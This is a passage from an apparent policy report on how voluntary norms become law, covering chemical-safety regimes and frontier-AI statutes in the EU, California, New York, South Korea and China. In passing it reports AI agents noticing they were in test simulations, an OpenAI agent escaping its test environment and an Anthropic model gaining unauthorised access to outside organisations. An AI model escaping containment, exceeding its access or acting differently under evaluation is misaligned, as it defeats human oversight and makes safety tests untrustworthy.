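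They noted that the EU made up 15 to 22 percent of the world AI market, depending on the method of estimation, and that multinational companies dominated the industry. They also expected the EU to regulate earlier and more strictly than the United States. But the draft law placed its main duties on uses it called "high-risk", which the Commission put at 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market, and many of these were unlikely to spread EU rules abroad. Governments tend to buy systems for policing or border control from suppliers close to home, and credit scoring is mostly a national business. Medical devices were more likely to spread the rules, because manufacturers usually sell one product worldwide and would have to repeat expensive safety studies for a second one.

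The forecast was more cautious about general-purpose models such as GPT-3. The Commission's draft did not class them as high-risk, though France had proposed duties for some of them in May 2022. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a Brussels effect was likely for some of these models, depending on whether the final law covered them and whether complying would require changes to the main training run. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers them. However, much of the forecast concerned products such as hiring software, and its success or failure for those products is weak evidence about rules for frontier models.

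Siegmann and Anderljung were also more doubtful about foreign governments than about companies. They thought China might copy some of the rules, as it had copied other EU laws, but considered federal adoption in the United States much less likely. Researchers had often shown companies spreading Californian and American rules through the lobbying Vogel described, but they knew of only one demonstrated case for an EU regulation, an environmental management scheme. Other cases may exist that nobody has studied, but a forecast that relies on lobbying by companies has less evidence behind it for EU rules than for Californian ones.

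### Delaying or withholding a product

One objection is that a developer has more choices than complying or leaving. It can release a model elsewhere first and bring it to the strict market months later, or withhold only some features there. Siegmann and Anderljung recognized this possibility and thought higher costs would discourage small companies more than large ones. Bradford argues that few companies can afford to give up the European market, but a three-month delay costs much less than leaving it.

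Suppose the developer in the earlier example has only one duty, to run a three-month test before release. Suppose also that it would earn its $1,000 million evenly over a year, after which a newer model would replace this one. Waiting everywhere would cost it $250 million. If the strict market provides 20 percent of its earnings, waiting only there would cost $50 million and require no second version. The rule would then delay release in the strict market without changing anything elsewhere.

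Two things weaken this argument. A competitor that finishes its tests earlier can win customers while the developer waits, and the example leaves out that loss. A test result is also harder to confine to one country than a release date. If a test finds that the model helps people make weapons, the developer has that knowledge wherever it has already released the model, and continuing to sell it unchanged would count heavily against the developer in a negligence case.

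Delaying a model's release in a strict market can also weaken the rule itself. Companies there may complain that foreign competitors have better models, and their government may relax the law to get those models sooner. Bradford expects the main limit on the EU's regulatory power to come from inside the EU, and this is one way that could happen. The threat of delay works best for the developers with the most capable models, because their customers have no good substitute.

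Developers can withhold a model from a foreign market much more easily than they can escape their own government. The US export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 worked because the company was in American territory, not because it had many American customers. Bradford would class this as coercion, not a Brussels effect. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, lists export controls on chips alongside the Brussels and California effects as ways one country's rules can shape AI elsewhere without negotiation. The EU's market is large enough to make it one of the great powers whose agreement Drezner considers necessary. But few leading developers are based there, so the US and Chinese governments have more direct power over companies in a dispute about how they train frontier models.

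## How some voluntary chemical safety norms became law and others did not

The ozone treaties are a weak test of the staged theory because the theory's supporters chose them for their success. Chemical safety as a whole is a fairer test because governments and companies have tried several voluntary norms on the same industry since the 1980s, with different results. A procedure for exports became a treaty and a labelling system became national law, while the industry's own code of conduct has stayed voluntary for 37 years.

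### Consent to imports of hazardous chemicals

Companies often sold poorer countries pesticides that their own governments had banned, and the importing countries seldom had the staff to find out. In 1985 the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) issued a voluntary code of conduct on pesticides. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) followed in 1987 with the London Guidelines on sharing information about traded chemicals. In 1989 the two bodies added a prior informed consent procedure to both texts. FAO and UNEP sent importing governments an account of each listed chemical's risks and asked whether they would accept future shipments. They then passed the answers to exporting countries, which had no legal duty to respect them.

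The push for a treaty came from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks, says in its *Summary report, 9–14 March 1998* (1998) that the summit's action plan asked for full participation in the procedure, including "possible mandatory applications". The Rotterdam Convention's own history describes the plan in stronger terms, as a call for a legally binding instrument by 2000. In 1994 and 1995, FAO and UNEP turned the plan's request into a mandate to negotiate, and governments held five rounds of talks between March 1996 and March 1998.

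Delegates already had a working procedure, but they still needed more than a hundred working papers in the final six-day session. African governments wanted the treaty to cover chemicals in transit through a country. The United States opposed wording that would have given richer countries greater responsibility. The worst dispute was over whether the treaty could override trade agreements. Delegates moved that question from the binding articles to the preamble, but so many governments then wanted to record their own interpretations of the compromise that Australia warned the whole treaty could fall apart.

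Sixty-one countries signed the convention in Rotterdam in September 1998 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 10–11 September 1998*, 1998). It initially covered 22 pesticides and five industrial chemicals. It needed 50 ratifications to take effect, and did so in February 2004. Until then, governments applied the new procedure voluntarily, and over 170 countries named an authority to run it. That is very wide participation for a voluntary scheme, although naming an authority takes a government little effort.

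The treaty made three duties binding. An importing country must respond within nine months of the date when the guidance on a chemical is sent out, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Database of Import Responses*. An exporting country must make sure its companies do not ship a chemical against the importer's decision. The Rotterdam Convention's *The Prior Informed Consent (PIC) Procedure* explains that a country refusing a chemical must also stop making it for home use and refuse it from every other source, so a government can't use a health rule to protect its own manufacturers. On Abbott and Snidal's scales, the procedure went from about [–,p,d] to [O,P,d].

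Some of the improvement came before the duties were binding. *Information in International Environmental Governance* (Krueger 2000) compared the 1989 procedure with the 1998 one and concluded that the legally binding version had made the exchange of information clearer and more transparent. But the paper appeared more than three years before the convention took effect, when countries were still following the new text by choice, so those gains probably came from better drafting.

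The treaty also requires less than its subject suggests, because it does not ban any chemical. All parties must agree before a chemical is added to its list. Blue asbestos was on the original list, according to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service. Since 2006, a small group of countries that has included the producers Russia and Kazakhstan has blocked the listing of white asbestos, the kind that companies still trade. The United States signed the convention but has never ratified it. In 1998, India and Tunisia asked for a fund to help poorer countries carry out their duties, but the conference postponed the request. In 2025, Bolivia still had import responses to send, according to BRS Conventions (2025), the secretariat for this treaty and two related ones.

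### Accepting another country's test results

In the 1970s the United States and the European Community both passed laws requiring companies to submit information on new chemicals before selling them. A company that sold in both markets could have to test the same substance twice. In 1981 the OECD addressed this with a binding decision that requires member governments to accept test results from other countries if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice. The guidelines describe how to run each test, and companies don't have to follow them. This arrangement is called Mutual Acceptance of Data, and several countries outside the OECD have also joined, according to the trade magazine StrategicRISK.

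Good Laboratory Practice exists because laboratories have cheated. In the 1970s, US inspectors found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested products for many large manufacturers, had fabricated data. A government cannot detect fabrication in a foreign study from the report alone, so it relies on a chain of checks.

Suppose a Japanese company wants to sell a new pesticide in Japan, Canada and Germany. It chooses a laboratory that uses the OECD methods. The laboratory keeps its test and storage areas apart to prevent contamination, calibrates its equipment and archives its records, all of which the OECD principles cover. Japanese inspectors visit the laboratory and check some of its finished studies against the raw data. Inspectors from other countries periodically check how well the Japanese authority does this. Canada and Germany must then accept the data without repeating the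 tests, although neither has visited the laboratory.

The duty covers only the data, so Canada and Germany still decide for themselves whether the pesticide is safe enough to sell. The EU withdrew approval of the weedkiller atrazine in 2004 because of groundwater contamination, but American farmers still use it. The system has therefore aligned testing methods but not levels of protection.

The savings are large because testing is expensive, at about €21.5 million for one new pesticide ingredient by the OECD's figures. *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (OECD, 2019) estimates that the OECD's chemical safety programme saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* breaks this down into €317.9 million in savings minus €8.8 million in costs, or about €36 saved for every euro spent. Companies also use 32,702 fewer animals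 a year to test new industrial chemicals.

This figure covers the whole programme, including shared formats for submitting data and computer predictions that replace some tests, so it overstates the saving from mutual acceptance alone. It also depends on assumptions about what would happen without the system, for example, that companies would have to repeat 30 percent of their industrial chemical tests. Even a third of the estimated saving would be more than ten times the cost.

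### One labelling system, two national laws

The UN published the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals in 2003. It sets criteria for deciding how dangerous a chemical is and prescribes the symbols and warnings that go on the label. HSE's *Background*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that the system is not a treaty, so each country or trading bloc has to pass its own law to give it force. The EU adopted it in 2008 through a regulation on classification, labelling and packaging. The United States adopted it in 2012, when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rewrote its rule on chemical hazards at work.

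Countries choose which parts of the UN's Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS) to adopt. J. J. Keller, an American publisher of compliance guides, calls these parts "building blocks" and notes that the UN revises the GHS every two years but countries don't have to adopt every revision. The EU and US versions therefore differ.

| | European Union | United States |
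|---|---|---|
| Edition of the UN system | Roughly the seventh | The third from 2012, the seventh since 2024, with some parts of the eighth |
| Products covered | Chemicals for workplaces and for consumers | Chemicals at work |
| Hazards to the environment | Included | Not included, because OSHA regulates workplaces |
| Liquids with a flash point between 60 and 93°C | Not classed as flammable | Classed in the lowest flammability category |
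| National additions | Hormone-disrupting chemicals, since 2023 | Dusts that can explode |

A solvent whose vapour can first catch fire at 75°C needs a fire warning in an American factory but not in a European one. EcoMundo, a compliance software company, lists this difference in *Whats is GHS?*. According to HSE Blog's *Difference Between CLP and GHS* (2026), a company can't classify a substance once and use the result everywhere. The article also reports that neither the EU nor the United States has yet adopted the eleventh edition of the GHS, which came out in September 2025.

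This is the easiest way for a voluntary norm to become binding. Each government could leave out whatever it found awkward and nobody had to ratify anything, so the norm became law in the two largest Western markets within a decade. As a result, the rules converged only partly. A worker who moves from Rotterdam to Houston will recognise most of the symbols, but a manufacturer selling in both markets still needs two sets of paperwork.

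### What the industry's own code achieved

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the next few years public opinion turned against the chemical industry, including companies with good records. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, created Responsible Care, based on a Canadian programme. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

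The codes specified how companies should organise their work, but not what results they had to achieve. For example, a company had to reduce its waste continuously but could comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year. The association, whose approach one board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", expelled no company in its first decade for falling short.

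King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register of the toxic chemicals that American factories emit, to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity. They calculated how much a facility of a given size and industry would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

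Members tended to be larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more for their size and industry. After 1990 their scores also improved more slowly. The gap was small, at 0.045 points a year against a typical yearly variation of about 0.4, and it was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That second test has little power because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left partway through. King and Lenox are therefore fairly confident that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement, but more cautious about whether it slowed that improvement.

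After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members but only about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to companies outside it. Membership may also have worked as insurance, since a company could cite it after an accident as proof that it had followed accepted practice. King and Lenox caution that members may have reported emissions more carefully than others, which would make them look dirtier, and that their models explain only a small part of the differences between companies.

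Later research agrees about pollution but found that membership reduced accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covered a longer period and corrected for the kinds of company that join. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants. Its companion paper, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), found that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. Another method put the reduction at only 0.66 per 100, so its size is uncertain. Membership may have reduced accidents but not pollution because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours.

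The industry argued that the programme had changed. In 2002 an industry representative told The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and from 2005 members had to be certified by an outside body. King and Lenox had recommended involving informed outsiders, and *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by King's business school, Tuck School of Business, cites a federal report that credits their work with helping to improve the programme. Yet *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found none on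 accidents either.

Responsible Care's certifiers checked whether a company had a sound management system, but a company could have one without reducing its emissions. Outside audits under the White House accord could have the same problem.

Responsible Care never became law in the United States, but Bhopal led to other laws. In 1986 Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, and in 1992 OSHA issued a binding rule on preventing major chemical accidents. The inventory made it possible to find out whether the voluntary programme worked. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI is currently one of them, because no public register records how often each developer's models cause harm.

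### What separated the cases

The Global Framework on Chemicals, which governments, companies and campaign groups adopted in Bonn in September 2023, is also voluntary. One of its 28 targets is for governments to adopt the UN labelling system by 2030, as appropriate to their circumstances. The framework replaced a voluntary one from 2006, which missed its goal of minimising the harm from chemicals by 2020. Three years is too short to judge whether the new framework will become binding, since the consent procedure took fifteen. But governments chose another voluntary framework after 17 years' experience of the old one.

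| Norm | Voluntary stage | What became binding | Who wanted it binding, or stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior informed consent | 1989 to 2004 | A treaty duty to respect importers' decisions | Importing countries, and exporters already under such a law |
| Mutual Acceptance of Data | None for the duty to accept data; the test methods remain voluntary | An OECD duty to accept test results | Companies selling in several countries, and their regulators |
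| Globally Harmonized System | 2003 to 2008 in the EU, to 2012 in the US | National labelling laws | Companies shipping across borders |
| Responsible Care | Since 1989 | Nothing | People living near plants, who had other laws to turn to |
| Global Framework on Chemicals | Since 2023 | Nothing | No single group, because the targets are so broad |

The norms that became law all concern something that crosses a border, such as a drum of pesticide, a test report or a label. If one country does its part badly, an official or a company in another country has a reason to complain and often a way to respond. Responsible Care covered how companies run their plants, which foreign customers can't see in the product, as in Scharpf's example of steel.

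National law also came first more often than the staged theory suggests. The laws on new chemicals created the demand for mutual acceptance, and OSHA had a rule on chemical hazards long before it adopted the UN labels. The European Community put the voluntary consent procedure into its own law in 1992, six years before governments adopted the treaty. This gave European exporters a reason to want their competitors bound too, though the record of the talks does not show whether they lobbied for it. In these cases, a voluntary norm became binding partly because it could change or extend an existing law.

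Technical agreement was not enough to overcome the objections of countries that stood to lose from binding rules. Chemists have agreed for decades that white asbestos causes cancer, but it is still not on the Rotterdam list. Agreement about methods was, however, essential for mutual acceptance of test data.

None of the three norms obliges a government to ban or restrict a chemical on its own market, so a sceptic could say that only undemanding norms became binding, as Downs and colleagues would predict. But governments accepted stricter duties in the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent pollutants that took effect in 2004. Its negotiators wanted to eliminate or restrict twelve chemicals, seven of which were also among the first 27 on the Rotterdam list. Governments negotiated the treaty directly, without a long voluntary stage, and included funding for poorer countries. The chemical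 record therefore supports the staged theory for procedures, but it gives little reason to think that strict limits need a voluntary stage first.

### How far AI evaluations resemble chemical tests

Mutual Acceptance of Data is the most tempting model for AI, because the AI safety institutes already run joint tests and write shared guidance. It worked for chemicals partly because the tests were simple to define. To measure a substance's toxicity to fish, for example, a laboratory exposes groups of fish to different concentrations for 96 hours and calculates the concentration that kills half of them. Before the OECD adopts a new method, several laboratories usually try it on the same substances to see whether their results agree.

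A pure sample of a pesticide is the same substance in every country, but an AI model's behaviour depends on its instructions, the tools it can use and the filters around it, and the developer may change any of these the week after the test. Test results also depend on the tester's effort and skill. If a model fails to write working attack code, a more skilled tester might have got it to do so. Some agents in the institutes' joint tests also noticed that they were in a simulation, which could change how they behave in a way that does not happen with fish in a chemical test.

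Chemical tests are less conclusive than this comparison implies. Nobody gives people a new pesticide to find the lethal dose, so regulators often take the highest dose that did not harm animals and divide it by 100 to allow for differences between species and between people. The factor of 100 is a convention regulators agreed on. AI evaluators could adopt similar conventions, such as a fixed number of attempts or hours of expert effort for each test, before they fully understand what the results predict.

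Good Laboratory Practice is the part of the chemical system that AI could copy soonest, because it concerns the honesty of the record and does not depend on any one method, so it would stay useful when the tests went out of date. Applied to AI, it would require testers to record the exact version of the model, the instructions and tools it had, and every attempt they made, including the failures. Inspectors could then regrade a sample of the transcripts.

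A similar system for AI would need inspectors with a legal right to enter laboratories and see the raw data, which most AI safety institutes lack. It would also need companies with a reason to support it. Chemical companies supported mutual acceptance of test data between countries because two large markets required them to submit data, and repeating a pesticide's tests could cost millions of euros. AI developers can still sell in most countries without passing any government's test.

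The Rotterdam procedure fits AI less well, although the demand for it might be similar. Most countries import their AI, just as many once imported pesticides they knew little about, and they could use an official account of a model's risks and a right to refuse it. But a refusal would be harder to enforce for a model than for a pesticide, which customs officers can stop at the port. The government would have to rely on the developer to block users in its country, and the developer could not do that if it had published the weights.

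## From AI company commitments to AI safety statutes

Some of the AI companies' promises became law within two years, while the chemical industry's code is still voluntary after 37 years. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. By the end of January 2026 the European Union, California and South Korea had binding rules on some of the same subjects, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027.

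Most of these laws cover some or all of five promises: to publish a safety framework, set risk thresholds, admit outside evaluators, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains only the first three. The companies will consider outside evaluators' results "as appropriate" and promise to "work toward information sharing", but the text has no duty to report incidents to a government and no clause on employees who raise concerns. At least two of the five promises must therefore have come from another source.

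### How the EU Code of Practice works

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this category. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the models secure. It does not define what counts as a good evaluation or an undue delay. The article rates roughly [O,–,D] on Abbott and Snidal's scales, because its duties are binding but vague, and the European Commission's AI Office can interpret and enforce them.

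The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted over nine months and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the missing detail. Its safety chapter sets out ten commitments with detailed measures under each (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, and signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that use other methods. Signing is voluntary, and companies may show compliance in other ways (Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), but Article 55 binds them whether or not they sign.

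This is a weaker safe harbour than the one for toys, which creates a legal presumption of compliance. According to the Code's safety chapter, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Under the Act, companies may rely on the Code until the EU publishes an official standard for these duties, and only that standard would create the presumption. The AI Office could therefore find that a company followed the Code and still broke Article 55, although that would be awkward after the Commission called the Code adequate.

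The AI Office cannot fine a signatory just for breaking the Code, because any fine must rest on a breach of the Act. But a company that departs from the Code can no longer use it as evidence of compliance and has to prove compliance in some other way. The Act also requires the Commission to take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine.

Suppose a signatory notifies the Commission on 1 March that it is training a model above the threshold, and plans to release it on 1 June. It must finish its safety framework by 29 March, four weeks after the notice, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Before release it must assess the model's risks in full, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It must send the AI Office a report by 1 June explaining why the risks are acceptable. If the company learns on 10 September that the model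 was involved in a serious cyberattack, it must submit its first incident report by 15 September.

This process changes the five promises in different ways. A signatory's framework must include measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company chooses the tiers itself and may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable after adding a safety margin. It must publish a summary of the framework only where that is necessary to assess or reduce risks, so the public may see less than the AI Office does.

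Outside evaluators must test the model before release unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, the company must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to health or property. The Code does least for whistleblowers, mentioning a ban on retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture. The chapter's chairs saw this gap and, in a statement that appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel. The office has since done so, and the AI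 Act extends the EU's general whistleblower law of 2019 to people who report breaches of the Act.

### The first enforcement actions in Europe

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties took effect, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Office can now demand documents, test models and order a company to reduce risks, and the Commission can have a model withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

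The European Commission describes technical talks with companies as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when talks are not enough. Even so, the AI Office used one of those powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, with one set of questions on safety and another on copyright and transparency.

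Two incidents that summer shaped the AI Office's safety questions. In the Hugging Face hack, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment, and in a separate incident a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent both companies requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The reports up to early December describe requests and warnings but no fines or recalls.

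Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the two incidents. One difficulty may be that the Act's duties concern models on the EU market, while the OpenAI agent was still in a test environment. The Code is broader because its signatories also promise to manage risks during development. OpenAI signed the Code, so if the hack counted as a serious incident, the company had to file a first report within five days of learning about it. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post.

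The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers often. Stan (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026) counted 36 people in the office's model evaluation unit. The Code's chairs had asked for 100 in the AI safety unit.

### California and New York

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI models. The next year he signed a less strict one, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

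California's SB 53 makes a company's own promises binding. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the statute, shows that a large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including thresholds, outside assessment and the security of model weights, but the company decides what to promise on each. A California State Assembly committee noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow the company's own framework.

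If a company's framework says that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, the company breaks the law by skipping a test. A competitor that promised only to "consider" outside tests may be able to skip them legally. This rewards vague drafting, although the law limits it a little. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

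SB 53 also has a safe harbour, but only for incident reporting. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, which developers can choose to follow instead. For example, it could designate voluntary federal guidance that asks for reports within ten days. A developer that chose to follow that guidance would break Californian law by reporting after the tenth day, although the guidance itself has no legal force.

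The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Other incidents must involve either harm from a "catastrophic risk" (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. The Hugging Face hack would probably not qualify unless the agent had deceived OpenAI in that way. The EU Code, by contrast, asks for a report of any serious cybersecurity breach.

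California's whistleblower protections go further than the EU Code's. Developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger, or use contracts to prevent them from reporting it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who wins a lawsuit can recover legal fees.

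New York mostly copied California. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with lawmakers. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a clash between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. The original bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in computation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how California's definitions replaced that test. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the maximum penalties also fell to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

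The final version still differs in some ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists no whistleblower clause in the act, though New York's general labour law already protects employees who report serious dangers to public health or safety.

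### South Korea and China

South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit and passed its AI Basic Act seven months later. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must send the results to the science ministry. The Act does not require them to publish a framework, define thresholds or hire outside evaluators. The ministry can order a company to correct a failure, and a company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

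China began earlier and with different concerns. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A standards committee then set out what the assessment should check. Under its 2024 text, companies should have a test bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95 percent of them. In 2025 the text became a "recommended" national standard, which companies are not legally required to follow. But a company needs the regulator's approval to launch, and officials use the standard to judge applications, so it works like a licence condition.

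These rules deal mainly with illegal or politically sensitive content. Chinese norms on catastrophic risk are still mostly voluntary. One Chinese company, Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments, and in December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic set of safety commitments through an industry alliance.

### The five promises side by side

| Promise | Seoul, 2024 | European Union | California and New York | South Korea | China |
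|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Full copy to the AI Office, public summary where needed | Publish it and comply with it | Send results to the ministry | Assessment goes to the regulator |
| Set risk thresholds | Limits beyond which a company will not develop or deploy | Measurable tiers, and no release if risks are unacceptable | Describe the thresholds the company uses | No | Pass marks, mostly for content |
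| Admit outside evaluators | "As appropriate" | Yes, with two exceptions | Describe any use of them | No | Optional, but officials test models |
| Report serious incidents | No | Within 2 to 15 days | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Monitor and respond | General cybersecurity rules, within hours |
| Protect whistleblowers | No | General EU law and a reporting channel | Specific protection in California only | No | No AI-specific rule |

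The laws also use different routes to give these promises force.

| Law | In force | Main route | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Safe harbour through the Code | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Companies' own frameworks become binding, with a safe harbour for incident reports | $1 million per violation |
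| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Copying California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Direct duties, with details in a decree | 30 million won |
| China's generative AI measures | August 2023 | Approval based on a recommended standard | Depends on other laws; regulators can also suspend a service |

International standards play a small part in this process. California requires a developer to describe how it incorporates them, but a developer could comply by explaining that it uses very few. The state's technology department must also consider them each year when it recommends changes to the law's definitions. The EU Code says only that signatories "may be able to rely" on international standards that cover the same topics.

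The Code's one stronger link is a requirement that signatories, when looking for risks, take into account relevant information from bodies the AI Office endorses for the purpose. The Code gives the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example. If the AI Office endorsed the network, its findings would acquire some weight under EU law.

### Where the wording came from

The order of events shows that the Seoul commitments did not simply lead to the statutes. EU governments gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the British and South Korean governments announced the companies' commitments, and the content of Article 55 was already settled by then. In California, Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047, a bill requiring safety protocols, three months before the summit.

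The Seoul text partly copied what American companies had already done or promised. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published one four days before the summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says that developers will publish frameworks "unless they have already done so". The Seoul text's list of current best practices closely follows eight promises that companies made to the White House in July 2023.

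Governments were already involved before that. The White House had negotiated the 2023 promises, and Britain had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit.

The clearest case of international wording entering law comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Recital 110 of the AI Act repeats the phrase and attributes the concern to "international approaches". The Act also requires the AI Office to take such approaches into account when it helps to draw up codes. The Code cites that requirement when it lists the four risks every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The declaration thus influenced which risks the law covers, but there is little sign that it influenced what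 companies must do about them.

The Code never mentions the Seoul commitments, but some of its clauses resemble them. Under both, companies should explain whether and how governments or other outsiders influence their decisions about a model's risks. The resemblance might come from the commitments, the companies' frameworks, or the people involved. Yoshua Bengio, for example, chaired one of the groups that drafted the safety chapter and led the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit.

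California's statute is more explicit about its sources. The legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some were not reporting consistently or in enough detail. It also credited a working group on frontier models convened by the governor. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reports that Wiener's office changed the bill to match the group's recommendations more closely. The findings do not mention Seoul, but an analysis for the California State Assembly quotes the International AI Safety Report on the danger of waiting for stronger evidence. This suggests that the summits influenced California more through shared research than through promises.

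California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations", a phrase from a domestic source, President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. New York's version, as published by the New York State Senate, repeats some of California's findings almost word for word.

Seoul may still have helped. Only a few companies had published frameworks before the summit, and about a dozen had done so by early 2025. After that, legislators could more easily call frameworks an industry practice, and companies had a harder time saying they were unworkable. This supports the staged view's premise that domestic advocates can use a voluntary norm to argue for a law. But the norm they used was mainly the companies' own practice, and the legislature acted because that practice had fallen short.

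### The Council of Europe convention

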